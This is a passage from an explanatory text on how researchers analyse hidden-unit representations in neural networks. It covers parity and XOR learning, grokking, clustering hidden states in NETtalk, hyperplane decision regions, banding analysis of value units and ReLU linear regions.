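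In what they describe as a preliminary attempt at a remedy, Abbe, Bengio and their co-authors added a penalty that favours symmetric functions. The idea is much the same as Bullinaria's equal weights.

### Finding two relevant inputs among many

Most recent theoretical work is on a different task, called sparse parity. The network receives random patterns of perhaps 100 inputs, the correct output is the parity of a few of them, and the network has to learn from the examples which inputs to ignore. If two inputs are relevant, all four of their combinations appear constantly in training, so the network never has to predict the output for a missing combination.

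No single input predicts the output here either, but the hidden units' nonlinearity gives gradient descent a way to start. A ReLU unit with a weight of 1 from each of two inputs, written as 1 and −1, has net inputs of 2, 0, 0 and −2 for the four patterns, and activations of 2, 0, 0 and 0. If we multiply each net input by the product x₁x₂ and average, the result is 0 because the 2 and the −2 cancel. The same calculation with the activations gives 0.5. The unit is therefore correlated with XOR before any training, and gradient descent can strengthen that correlation.

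*SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2023) proved that a network can discover the recoding through standard training of both layers. At first the network's outputs are tiny and the hidden units develop almost independently. In some units, the weights from the two relevant inputs grow exponentially. Large incoming weights increase the outgoing weight, and vice versa, so these units outgrow the rest, and only a small fraction of the units need to find the relevant inputs. The number of examples needed is roughly proportional to the number of inputs, d, apart from logarithmic factors. Networks whose hidden weights barely move from their random start need about d².

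The number of examples needed to learn a parity rises steeply with k, the number of relevant inputs. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that about dᵏ⁻¹ examples are enough, where d is the total number of inputs. With 100 inputs, and ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, this gives 100 examples for k = 2, 10,000 for k = 3 and a million for k = 4. Intermediate answers help a great deal. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a task in which revealing one intermediate bit turns a parity of three inputs into a parity of two, which fits Clark and Thornton's proposal that learners should proceed in stages.

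Parity is hard to learn even when the learner knows that the rule is a parity and there are only 2ᵈ candidates, so the difficulty does not depend on the infinite number of possible recodings that Clark and Thornton blamed. Suppose a learner guesses a set of relevant inputs, multiplies them together and averages the product's agreement with the output. The result is 1 if the guess is exactly right and 0 if it is wrong by even one input, so a near miss scores no better than any other wrong guess. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general result that a learner using only averages must measure exponentially many of them or measure them with exponential precision. A learner that uses individual examples can instead treat each one as a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2 and solve for the relevant inputs quickly, provided that all the labels are correct.

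When every input is relevant, there is only one candidate, but Abbe, Cornacchia and their co-authors found that success still depends on the starting weights. If each hidden weight starts randomly at 1 or −1, a large enough two-layer ReLU network can learn the full parity in a number of steps that grows polynomially with d. If the starting weights come from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, they prove that gradient descent, with a little noise and a particular error measure, does no better than guessing after any polynomial number of steps.

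When a hidden unit's weights are all 1 or −1, its net input depends only on how many inputs differ in sign from their weights. Whether that number is odd or even gives the parity of the inputs or, for some units, its opposite. With enough such units, the full parity is linearly separable in the activation space before training begins. In one proof, training changes only the output weights. The network then gets the right answer on every pattern, but it has not learned the recoding, because the starting weights supplied it.

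Parity can be hard to learn even when there are no local minima. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies full parity in a tree of small multiplying units, a different architecture from the layered networks above. A downhill path leads out of a half-learned state, but the loss surface there is extremely flat and gets flatter as the number of inputs grows.

### When generalisation comes late

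Gradient descent can slowly amplify the weights from the relevant inputs even during a long plateau in performance, according to work that *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) reviews. In some cases the network fits its training examples perfectly long before it does well on new ones, a delayed generalisation that researchers call "grokking".

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data*, proved that a network can discover the right recoding from examples for a version of XOR. Their inputs are points scattered around four centres in a high-dimensional space. Opposite centres share a label, as in XOR, and a fixed fraction of the training labels are wrong. After one step of gradient descent, the network classifies every training point as labelled, including the mislabelled ones, but is right on only about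 half of new points. Some steps later, it is right on nearly all new points and still reproduces the wrong training labels.

The early fit is possible because the training points are nearly at right angles to one another, so a hyperplane can separate them however they are labelled. After one training step, the network is approximately a linear classifier, which cannot solve XOR in general. Further training turns the hidden units' weights towards the four centres. The proof applies only when there are far more dimensions than training points, and it covers only a limited number of steps.

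Results on sparse parity are mixed. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) reports long plateaus in ordinary training with two relevant inputs out of 400, three out of 100 and four out of 50. Modifying how the hidden weights are updated shortened the plateaus to a few passes through the data. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) also found a delay, whose length changed about fourfold when the learning rate changed fourfold. But in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), 15 networks learned parities of three inputs out of 20, 30 or 40, and in every one, accuracy on new patterns rose together with training accuracy.

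The amount of data may account for some of the disagreement. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026) reviews the explanations and describes work by Kumar and colleagues in which the delay occurs only with an intermediate number of examples, enough to learn the relevant inputs eventually but few enough to memorise first. Others attribute the delay to weight decay, a steady pressure towards smaller weights that gradually replaces a memorised solution. Kumar and colleagues obtained a delay without weight decay, so weight decay cannot be the whole explanation.

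For sparse parity, Merrill and colleagues observed that a large group of hidden units fits the training set before the transition. Around the transition, a much smaller group grows rapidly while most of the others fade, and the small group alone then reproduces the network's answers. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) builds a simplified model of this competition. Leon's own experiments are consistent with this, since regulating how much each hidden unit is used helped most on both sparse parity and noisy XOR, followed by removing connections. Leon says nobody has yet unified these accounts.

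### Different rules for the same examples

All the networks that failed Clark and Thornton's 1997 test had found a correct recoding of their training set. The output unit's hyperplane separated the hidden states of the 15 training patterns by odd and even count, as it does in a network that has learned parity. An analyst who looked only at those states could not tell whether a network had learned parity. Xu and colleagues' network likewise separates its training points perfectly both before and after it learns the XOR structure.

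A correct recoding keeps training inputs separate when they need different outputs, unlike the failed XOR runs of 1986, which merged such inputs. But it does not determine the rule, even when the training set includes every combination of the values in use. In the six-example table, the output is 1 when the inputs differ by 1, but all six rows also fit the rule that the output is 1 when the sum is odd. The two rules disagree when the inputs are 4 and 1, which differ by 3 and add up to 5. Clark and Thornton present the difference rule as completely general, but the table supports the sum rule equally well.

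An analyst can decide between such rules by running new inputs through the network or by finding a property of the weights that holds for all inputs. For example, if each hidden unit has equal weights from every input, patterns with the same number of active inputs produce the same hidden state, including patterns that were not in the training data.

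## How are hidden states clustered, and what did this show in NETtalk?

When a network has two hidden units, an analyst can plot the hidden states and look for groups by eye. NETtalk, the network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained to pronounce English, had 80 hidden units in its standard version. To find groups among its states, they used hierarchical clustering, which builds a tree by repeatedly merging the two closest groups of points.

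### From hidden states to a tree

The analyst starts with one recorded hidden state for each input. When there are thousands of states, analysts commonly average them by category, for example over every case in which the letter "c" has the sound "k". Each average is a point in the same activation space as the individual states.

The analyst next chooses how to measure the distance between two states. One option is Euclidean distance. Another is 1 minus the correlation between the states across the hidden units, which ignores how strongly the units are active overall. For example, the states (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.6, 0.9) are 0.75 apart by the first measure but 0 apart by the second, because they are perfectly correlated. The analyst then calculates the distance between every pair of states and records the results in a table called the distance matrix.

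Merging then starts with each point as its own group. As Stanford NLP's *Hierarchical agglomerative clustering* describes, the procedure joins pairs of groups until only one remains. With n points, this takes n − 1 merges. The tree, or dendrogram, has the points at the bottom and shows each merge at a height equal to the distance between the two groups. Cutting the tree at some height divides the points into separate groups.

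The left-to-right order of the points means little, because the two branches below any merge can swap places. Two neighbours along the bottom may therefore belong to groups that join only at the top. The procedure also produces a tree from any set of points, even evenly scattered ones, so a large jump in height between one merge and the next is better evidence of distinct groups than the existence of branches.

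### Three linkage rules

Once a group has more than one member, the analyst needs a rule for its distance from other groups. *Hierarchical clustering methods* defines three such linkage rules:

- Single linkage takes the distance between the two nearest members, one from each group.
- Complete linkage takes the distance between the two farthest members.
- Average linkage takes the mean of the distances over all pairs with one member in each group.

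The choice can change the tree. Suppose a layer of two hidden units produces the states A (0.10, 0.20), B (0.30, 0.20), C (0.52, 0.20), D (0.76, 0.20) and E (0.76, 0.50). Four of them lie in a row with slowly widening gaps, and E is above the end of the row. Their distance matrix is:

| | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| B | | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| C | | | 0.24 | 0.38 |
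| D | | | | 0.30 |

All three rules begin by merging A and B, and then they diverge.

| Merge | Single linkage | Complete linkage | Average linkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A with B, at 0.20 | A with B, at 0.20 | A with B, at 0.20 |
| 2 | AB with C, at 0.22 | C with D, at 0.24 | C with D, at 0.24 |
| 3 | ABC with D, at 0.24 | CD with E, at 0.38 | CD with E, at 0.34 |
| 4 | ABCD with E, at 0.30 | AB with CDE, at 0.72 | AB with CDE, at 0.51 |

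C is 0.22 from B, 0.24 from D and 0.42 from A. At the second merge, single linkage uses the shorter of C's distances to A and B, 0.22, so C joins them. Complete linkage uses the longer one, 0.42, so C joins D instead. If we cut each tree into two groups, single linkage gives ABCD and E, while complete and average linkage give AB and CDE.

Single linkage has added one point at a time along the row, although A and D are 0.66 apart. Stanford NLP's *Single-link and complete-link clustering* calls this chaining. Complete linkage favours compact groups, but a single outlier can distort them. For example, if five points lie on a line at 1.2, 4, 5.2, 6 and 6.9, the last four look like a group, with 1.2 as an outlier. Complete linkage first merges 5.2, 6 and 6.9. It then pairs 4 with the outlier, because 4 is 2.8 from the outlier and 2.9 from the far end of the group.

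K-means is a different kind of clustering, which produces no tree. The analyst chooses the number of groups, k, in advance. The algorithm starts with k provisional centres. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. The goal is a low sum of squared distances from points to their centres, which Stanford NLP calls the residual sum of squares. For the five hidden states and k = 2, the best division is AB and CDE, with a sum of 0.118. Depending on the starting centres, the algorithm can instead stop at ABC and DE, with a sum of 0.133, because every point there is already nearest to its own centre.

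### What NETtalk did

NETtalk received seven letters at a time and was trained to pronounce the middle one. Each position had 29 input units, 26 for the letters and three for punctuation and word boundaries, for a total of 203. Of the 26 output units, 21 stood for features of the sound, such as its position in the mouth and whether it was voiced, and five marked stress and syllable boundaries. To score an answer, Sejnowski and Rosenberg picked the phoneme (an elementary speech sound) whose code made the smallest angle with the network's output.

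The standard network had 18,629 weights: 16,240 from input to hidden units, 2,080 from hidden to output units, and 309 thresholds, one per unit. Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained it on the 1,000 most common English words and analysed it once it got 95% of the phonemes right. A network without hidden units got 82% right.

They argued that even their largest network was too small to memorise a dictionary. Damage experiments suggested that each weight needed only about 4 bits of precision, so the standard network could hold about 80,000 bits, while a dictionary of 20,012 words needed nearly 2,000,000. The argument is weaker for the network they analysed, because at the same rate its 1,000 training words would need about 100,000 bits, not much more than it could hold.

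Performance on new words is better evidence that such networks learned regularities. After training on the 1,000 words, a network with 120 hidden units got 77% of the phonemes right across the whole dictionary.

Single hidden units explained little about how NETtalk worked. Each input strongly activated about 20% of them, and most of the others were nearly off. One unit responded only to vowels, but most took part in several regularities. Sejnowski and Rosenberg therefore studied the activation pattern across all 80 units.

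### The tree of 79 averages

They suspected that the network organised its hidden states by letter-to-sound correspondence, meaning a letter paired with its sound in a particular word. The "c" of "cat" and the "c" of "city" belong to different correspondences. They averaged the hidden states for each correspondence in the training words, then clustered the resulting 79 points in 80-dimensional space using Euclidean distance and complete linkage.

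The top split in the tree separated vowels from consonants completely. Among the vowels, the next most important factor was the letter, so different sounds of the same letter tended to be close together. The consonants followed a mixed pattern that depended more on how similar they sounded.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained three networks from different starting weights. The networks' trees had the same main branches and differed only in some details, though the researchers gave no numerical measure of the agreement. They could not find units in different networks that did the same job. They concluded that the properties that stay constant across networks belong to groups of units, and suggested that the same might be true of neurons in the cortex.

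### A second network with a different output code

Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, analysed another version of the network. It also had 80 hidden units, but each of its 55 output units stood for one phoneme or special symbol, so the output code contained no articulatory features or stress marks. The training set was much larger, apparently 16,000 words, though the paper also gives 11,000. On 1,000 words outside the training set, the network got 90% of the phonemes right and 49% of the words entirely right.

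Rosenberg collected hidden states on these new words and averaged them by phoneme, regardless of the letter. He left out the roughly one-tenth of cases in which the network chose the wrong phoneme, and reports that including them made no significant difference. This gave 48 averages, which he compared by correlation instead of Euclidean distance. He calls his linkage rule "centroid" but defines it as the mean distance over all pairs of members, which is average linkage. In SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, "centroid" means the distance between two groups' mean points. Complete linkage gave him similar results.

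Vowels and consonants again formed the two main branches, with two exceptions on the consonant side, including the compound sound at the start of "one". Below that level, the pattern was the reverse of the first study's. The vowels divided by how the mouth produces them, first into front and back vowels and then by tongue height. The consonants grouped mainly by the letter that usually spells them. One group held the sounds at the start of "thin", "this", "chin", "shin" and "test", all of which can be spelled using the letter "t".

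To check the vowel pattern, Rosenberg applied factor analysis to the ten vowels that keep one mouth position throughout. Factor analysis looks for a few underlying variables, each a weighted combination of the original ones, that account for most of the variation in the data. Three factors accounted for 68% of it, and he interpreted them as lowness, backness and frontness. He then tested how well the factors predicted the textbook values for each vowel's place of articulation and tongue height.

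If the hidden states have this structure, the network should confuse vowels that are close together in it. To test this, Rosenberg ran the same analysis on the network's errors. Finally, he ran it on the dictionary, using only how often each letter spells each vowel.

| Data | Factors | Correlation with place | Correlation with height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 3 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Network's errors | 4 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
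| Spelling in the dictionary | 4 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

These correlations are less impressive than they look, because with only ten vowels, three or four factors made of random numbers would typically give a correlation of about 0.6 or 0.7. Both results for the errors narrowly missed statistical significance, so the errors support the vowel map only weakly. The errors do agree with the top of the tree, since the network mostly confused vowels with vowels and consonants with consonants.

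The spelling result is the most informative of the three because it involves no network. Similar vowels have similar spellings. For instance, the vowels of "boot" and "book" are both written with "o" or "u" in roughly equal shares. A network that receives letters will therefore tend to give such vowels similar hidden states, whether or not it represents anything about the tongue. Height may be an exception, since the hidden states predicted it better than spelling did. Rosenberg suggested that predicting height requires information from several letters, which the network had and his spelling table did not.

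### How much came from the output code?

The articulatory features in the output code could have produced the split between vowels and consonants in the first study, and Verschure (1992) argued in *Taking Connectionism Seriously* that they did. He counted how often each of 24 features appears in the codes for vowels and for consonants, and found that only eight appear in both. "Voiced", for example, appears in the codes of 21 consonants and one vowel. He concluded that the designers had supplied the distinction and then mistaken it for something the network had discovered.

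The count overstates the separation because it is based on feature names rather than units. The appendix to the 1987 paper lists only 21 feature units, and vowels and consonants share the six that give the position in the mouth. The unit that marks the "b" of "bet" as labial also marks the vowel of "Pete" as a front vowel. "Unvoiced" has no unit of its own and means that the "voiced" unit is off.

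Even so, Verschure was right that the code contains the distinction between vowels and consonants. Every vowel turns on at least one of three units for tongue height, and no consonant does. The only apparent exception is a symbol that the appendix illustrates with the word "logic". It probably stands for the "i", because its features are those of a high front vowel, though Verschure took it for the "c". The stress units also separate the two groups, because vowels carry stress marks while other letters carry arrows that point towards the stressed vowel.

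The code favours a split between vowels and consonants, but some pairs go against it, so clustering the codes would not necessarily reproduce the tree. Over the 21 feature units, the average squared distance, calculated from the appendix, is about 4.4 between two vowels, 4.1 between two consonants and 5.3 between a vowel and a consonant. However, the "b" of "bet" differs from the "s" of "sit" in five of these units but from the vowel of "Pete" in only four. The stress units widen the gap between vowels and consonants, since any vowel differs from any consonant in at least two of them.

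Rosenberg's network is a better test of whether the articulatory features cause the split, because its codes for any two phonemes differ in exactly two output units, which makes all pairs equally similar. Vowels and consonants still separated almost completely, so the articulatory features cannot be the only cause. The spelling table suggests that the input letters are another. In the dictionary, letters other than "a", "e", "i", "o", "u" and "y" account for at most 0.1% of the spellings of any of the ten vowels. The middle letter, which the network receives directly, is nearly enough on its own to tell a vowel from a consonant.

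The output code may also explain why the consonants grouped differently in the two studies. They grouped more by sound in the first network, where similar consonants had similar target outputs, and by letter in the second, where all targets were equally far apart. But the studies also differed in their training words, their distance measure and what they averaged, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the code. The difference for vowels may be partly superficial, since vowels that sound alike share letters and the second study did not average the letters separately.

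The code also matters for interpreting errors. Sejnowski and Rosenberg noted that their network often confused the "th" sounds of "thesis" and "these". These sounds differ in only one unit of their code, so a single wrong output can turn one into the other. Rosenberg's network confused the same sounds even though its code did not have this feature, which may be because both are spelled "th".

In a longer chapter, *Connectionist explanation*, Verschure extended his argument to the three networks with matching trees, holding that they had to agree because they had the same target patterns. Shared patterns make agreement more likely but don't guarantee it. The two XOR networks that Yang and colleagues published had the same inputs and targets, yet one merged 01 and 10 while the other brought 00 and 11 together. The agreement among the NETtalk networks is therefore a real finding about them,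 even if much of what they agree on was already in the spelling and the output code.

### What averaging assumes and hides

Both NETtalk trees show relations between averages. Averaging assumes that the analyst has chosen categories that are relevant to how the network works, and that the states in each category form one compact cloud. If they form two clouds, the average can fall in the empty space between them. For example, in the OR/AND network for XOR, the hidden states for 00 and 11 average to (0.5, 0.5), a state that no input produces.

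Averages can also be separate when the individual states overlap. Suppose one hidden unit has activations of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 for three cases of one sound and 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 for three cases of another. The averages are 0.4 and 0.7, so a boundary at 0.55 separates them, but one case of each sound is on the wrong side. The first study found complete separation of vowels and consonants among 79 averages, which doesn't show how many of the individual letters would fall on the wrong side.

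The opposite error is possible too. The average of the inputs 00 and 11 is (0.5, 0.5), and so is the average of 01 and 10. An analyst who saw only these averages would conclude that the two XOR classes were identical.

Each average also counts as one point, however many cases it contains, so a rare sound influences the tree as much as a common one, even though its average is less reliable. With complete linkage, one badly estimated average can act as an outlier and change which groups merge.

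In NETtalk, averaging the hidden states mainly loses information about context. Sejnowski and Rosenberg point out that the "a" is long in almost all words that end in "ave", such as "brave" and "gave", but not in "have". Averaging by letter and sound combines the "a" of "have" with the "a" of "bat", which follows the ordinary rule, so the tree could not show whether the network handled "have" as a special case.

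Clustering the individual states avoids this problem. Rosenberg mentions that he and Sejnowski did this for inputs with "c" in the middle and found regularities even among the irregular cases. But individual states can mislead in other ways. Those for exception words did so in a later model of reading, which Bullinaria (1994) examined with cluster analysis and three other methods in *Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud*.

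## How do hyperplanes divide the space of hidden states?

Cluster analysis uses the distances between hidden states, which a standard network never calculates. Each unit calculates a weighted sum instead, and an analyst who knows the weights can draw the hyperplanes these sums define.

### Boundaries in two different spaces

A hidden unit's boundary lies in the input space. For hidden unit j, with weights w and bias b, it is:

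wⱼ₁x₁ + wⱼ₂x₂ + … + bⱼ = 0

An output unit's boundary lies in the activation space. With weights v and bias c, it is:

v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + c = 0

In the XOR network with an OR unit and an AND unit, the OR boundary is the line x₁ + x₂ = 0.5 and the AND boundary is x₁ + x₂ = 1.5. These parallel lines cut the input square into three regions.

| Value of x₁ + x₂ | Inputs in the strip | Hidden state (OR, AND) | Output |
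|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.5 | 00 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 01 and 10 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| above 1.5 | 11 | (1, 1) | 0 |

All points in the same strip produce the same hidden state. The output unit's single boundary in the activation space, h₁ − h₂ = 0.5, corresponds to both edges of the middle strip in the input square.

Shonkwiler's *Separating the Vertices of N-Cubes by Hyperplanes* describes the general case. With threshold units, every hidden state is a corner of a cube with one axis per unit. Each corner that occurs stands for one region of the input space, and the output unit's hyperplane divides the corners into two sets. Some corners may stand for no region. In the XOR network, no input produces (0, 1), because any input that turns on AND also turns on OR.

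With logistic units, the hidden state changes gradually across each boundary instead of jumping from one corner to another. The output unit's boundary is still flat in the activation space but usually curved in the input space.

### Counting the regions

The largest number of regions that n hyperplanes can make in d dimensions is:

R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n hyperplanes. Two lines in a plane make at most 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 regions, and three lines make at most 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. Weenink (1991) notes in *Aspects of Neural Nets* that the hyperplanes reach this maximum when none are parallel and no more than d of them meet at one point. The OR and AND lines are parallel, so they make three regions instead of four.

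Adding one line at a time explains these numbers. A third line crosses the first two at two points, which divide it into three pieces. Each piece cuts an existing region in two, so the count rises from 4 to 7. A fourth line has four pieces and raises the count to 11. Alltop (1991), in *Neuron Requirements for Classification*, points out that only three of these 11 regions are enclosed and the other eight extend to infinity.

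Three threshold units have eight possible on/off patterns, but three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so at least one pattern never occurs. In a space with at least n dimensions, n hyperplanes can make up to 2ⁿ regions, which is enough for every pattern to have one.

### Which regions can an output unit select?

More regions do not always help. The parallel lines solve XOR with only three regions. If the two hidden units instead had the boundaries x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.5, the lines would cross and put each of the four inputs in its own region. But the hidden states would then be copies of the inputs, so the output unit would still have to compute XOR by itself.

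Weenink concludes that a network with one hidden layer can select only some combinations of regions, while a network with two can select any combination. Shonkwiler proved that one hidden layer is enough for a large family of shapes. Each is a convex polytope (a region with flat sides and no dents) that may have a smaller convex polytope removed from it, a still smaller one restored inside the hole, and so on. The XOR strip belongs to this family because it is everything above the OR line minus everything above the AND line. One hidden layer can also produce some shapes outside the family.

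### Decision regions and clusters

A decision region is a part of activation space in which every state leads to the same output. To find it, an analyst needs only the output weights and biases. If the network's answer is the class whose output unit has the highest net input, the boundary between classes i and j is where their net inputs are equal:

(vᵢ₁ − vⱼ₁)h₁ + (vᵢ₂ − vⱼ₂)h₂ + … + (cᵢ − cⱼ) = 0

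Ten classes have 45 such boundaries, one for each pair, but at most ten decision regions.

Unlike clusters, decision regions do not depend on which states the analyst has sampled. The five states A to E from the comparison of linkage rules can illustrate this. Suppose an output unit above their layer turns on when h₁ − h₂ is greater than 0.2.

| State | Position | h₁ − h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
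| A | (0.10, 0.20) | −0.10 | 0 |
| B | (0.30, 0.20) | 0.10 | 0 |
| C | (0.52, 0.20) | 0.32 | 1 |
| D | (0.76, 0.20) | 0.56 | 1 |
| E | (0.76, 0.50) | 0.26 | 1 |

With all five states, complete and average linkage both give the groups AB and CDE, which match the outputs. If the sample omits A, both rules merge B with C first and end with the groups BC and DE. C changes groups even though the network is the same and its output unit still gives the same output for C as for D and E.

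Decision regions also don't depend on a choice of distance. The rescaling of ReLU weights that changes the distances between states doesn't change any output unit's weighted sum, so each state stays in its region. But you can't tell from a decision region how the states inside it are arranged, and the region can include parts of activation space that no input reaches.

Analysts can also draw regions from labels, and these regions may be unrelated to the output weights. Wiles and Ollila, in *Intersecting regions*, trained a network with 20 hidden units to reproduce its input, which described a scene with up to two objects. Each object had one of three shapes and one of three colours, so there were 100 possible scenes. They labelled the hidden states and searched for the axes that best separated the labelled groups. States for scenes with a red object filled one region, states for scenes with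 a blue object filled another, and states for scenes with both lay where the two regions overlapped.

The states also separated by the number of objects, although no output unit had to indicate that number. This separation disappeared in a network with only eight hidden units. Wiles and Ollila suggest that the larger layer had enough capacity to preserve differences that the task did not require.

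### Scoring the hyperplanes of a trained network

In *Discriminability-Based Transfer between Neural Networks*, Pratt treated each trained hidden unit as a hyperplane in the input space and scored how much can be learned about an input's class from its side of the hyperplane. For two equally common classes, the score runs from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything) if the formula uses base-2 logarithms. On the four XOR inputs, the OR and AND lines each score 0.31. The line x₁ = 0.5 scores 0 because each side holds one input from each class.

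The line x₂ = 0.5 also scores 0, but the two lines together separate all four inputs. Scoring each hyperplane on its own therefore doesn't measure how well they separate the inputs in combination.

Pratt used the scores to reuse parts of one network in another, for example to move from recognising women's vowels to recognising men's. Hyperplanes that scored well on the new data kept large weights, which saturate a unit so that backpropagation barely moves its hyperplane. Poor ones received small weights so that training could move them. In one small demonstration, training took about 3,100 passes through the data with copied weights, about 600 with random weights and 390 with rescaled weights.

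Pratt then compared rescaled and random starts on seven tasks, running each 100 times per task. The rescaled networks learned faster on six tasks and equally fast on the seventh, and reached the same final accuracy as the random ones. Networks that started with unscaled copies ended up less accurate than those that started at random. So the positions of trained hyperplanes can help with a related task, but only if training can still move the ones that don't fit.

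Melnik and Pollack (1999) studied how hyperplanes act together. For threshold networks, including ones with several hidden layers, their algorithm finds the polytopes in the input space that lead to each output.

### Units that respond between two hyperplanes

A value unit's activation follows a bell-shaped curve. It falls once the net input passes a particular value, unlike the activation of a threshold, logistic or ReLU unit.

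Flake's *The Capacity of a Bump* studies a simplified, sharp-edged version that is on when its net input lies between −1 and 1. It has two parallel boundaries, where the net input equals −1 and 1. With both weights set to 2 and a bias of −2, a single such unit computes XOR.

| Input | Net input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | −2 | off |
| 01 | 0 | on |
| 10 | 0 | on |
| 11 | 2 | off |

The unit's boundaries are x₁ + x₂ = 0.5 and x₁ + x₂ = 1.5, the same as those of the OR and AND units. A unit with two parallel boundaries can compute all 16 functions of two binary inputs. As a hidden unit, it also maps the XOR classes to two clusters, which no single layer of threshold, logistic or ReLU units can do.

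Two value units in sequence can compute 4-bit parity, which explains how the networks Berkeley trained on that problem could solve it with one hidden unit. Suppose the hidden unit's net input is the number of active inputs minus 2, and its activation is e^(−net²).

| Inputs on | Number of patterns | Net input | Hidden activation | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −2 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.37 | 1 |
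| 2 | 6 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.02 | 0 |

An output value unit that responds only to hidden activations near 0.37 then gives the right answer for all 16 patterns.

### Bands of activation

The hidden unit in this example has only three levels of activation. In 1995 Berkeley and four colleagues found similar levels, which they called bands, in trained networks of value units. Berkeley describes the method in *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?*. The analyst makes one plot for each hidden unit, with a dot for every input pattern. A dot's horizontal position shows the activation, and a random vertical shift keeps the dots from overlapping. Where the dots form separate bands, the analyst looks for "definite features" of the patterns in each band, which are inputs that always have the same value, or pairs of inputs that are always equal or always opposite.

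The network had ten hidden units and judged 576 short logical arguments, classifying each by type and validity. One hidden unit had three bands of 192 arguments each, and each band contained all the arguments with one connective:

| Mean activation | Connective in the first premise |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | or |
| 0.11 | if … then |
| 0.82 | not both … and |

Most units were harder to interpret. In one unit, 456 arguments fell into a band at zero activation with no definite features. A band of 12 arguments shared five features, including the connective "or" and a negated first variable.

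Every valid argument of the form "If A then B; A; therefore B" produced the same combination of bands across the ten units. The features of those bands nearly matched the textbook rule, but they did not include a check that B was negated in both the premise and the conclusion or in neither. None of the training arguments required that check, so the bands describe a rule that works for these 576 arguments but might fail on others.

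In *Of Mushrooms and Machine Learning*, Dawson and Medler (1996) applied the method to a network with four hidden value units that sorted 8,124 descriptions of mushrooms into edible and poisonous. Of the 4,208 edible ones, 4,064 fell into the lowest band of all four units. The network mostly identified edible mushrooms by the absence of poisonous features.

The search for definite features is limited because it considers only single inputs and pairs. In the parity example, the band at 0.37 contains exactly the eight patterns with an odd number of active inputs. Each input is on in half of these patterns, and the two inputs in any pair are equal in half of them. The search would therefore find no definite features in this band, even though knowing whether a pattern is in the band solves the problem.

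A band can also contain chords with net inputs at opposite ends of a unit's range. *Connectionist Representations of Tonal Music* describes a network that names types of four-note chord. One hidden unit has positive weights from six of the twelve notes and negative weights from the other six. Its lowest band holds 24 chords, each with all four notes from just one of these sets. The net input is strongly positive for chords from one set and strongly negative for chords from the other, but the unit is off for both.

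Analysts also choose the bands by eye, as the software manual *Banding Analysis* explains, so two people may divide a blurred plot differently. The bands depend partly on the type of unit. Dawson and Medler report that the 1995 study did not find bands to be typical of logistic units, though later work found them in some other kinds of unit, according to the book on music.

### On/off patterns in ReLU networks

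A ReLU unit has one boundary, where its net input is 0. Together, the units' boundaries divide the input space into regions, each with its own pattern of units that are on or off. Within a region the same units stay on, so the network's output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Such a region is called a linear region.

Suppose the OR and AND units of the XOR network are ReLU units with the same two boundaries. Their activations are x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 and x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, or 0 where these are negative. The output unit has weights of 1 and −3 and answers 1 when its weighted sum is above 0.25. If s stands for x₁ + x₂, the three linear regions are:

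| Region | On/off pattern | Weighted sum at the output unit |
|---|---|---|
| s up to 0.5 | 00 | 0 |
| s from 0.5 to 1.5 | 10 | s − 0.5 |
| s above 1.5 | 11 | 4 − 2s |

The network's answer is 1 when s is between 0.75 and 1.875. Neither limit is the edge of a linear region, so the answer can change within a region. The inputs (1, 1) and (0.9, 0.8) both turn on both hidden units, but their weighted sums are 0 and 0.6, and they get different answers. This cannot happen with threshold units, because inputs with the same on/off pattern have the same hidden state.

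In a network with several hidden layers, later units also have flat boundaries in the activation space of the layer below. In the input space, these boundaries can bend wherever they cross the boundary of an earlier unit.

*Neural Ideals and Neural Codes* (Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla, 2026) records which on/off patterns the training examples of each class produce, treats all other patterns as forbidden for that class, and writes the result as a set of equations. For an XOR network with OR and AND units, the equations for output 1 require OR to be on, AND to be off and exactly one input to be on. The last requirement is XOR itself, which appears because the patterns include the input units.

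They state that an input belongs to a class exactly when its pattern satisfies that class's equations. For patterns of hidden units, this is true only if no pattern occurs in two classes, but the inputs (1, 1) and (0.9, 0.8) above break that condition.

Yerrapati and colleagues also trained a ReLU network with hidden layers of 64 and 16 units on images of handwritten digits. They report that images of the same digit tend to have similar patterns, but give no measure of the similarity. Grouping patterns by the number of units in which they differ would again be a form of cluster analysis, with a distance the analyst has chosen.

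### Too many regions, most of them empty

The number of regions soon becomes too large to inspect. The formula gives these maximum counts:

| Hyperplanes | In 2 dimensions | In 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 211 | 616,666 |
| 100 | 5,051 | 1.9 × 10¹³ |
| 1,000 | 500,501 | 2.7 × 10²³ |

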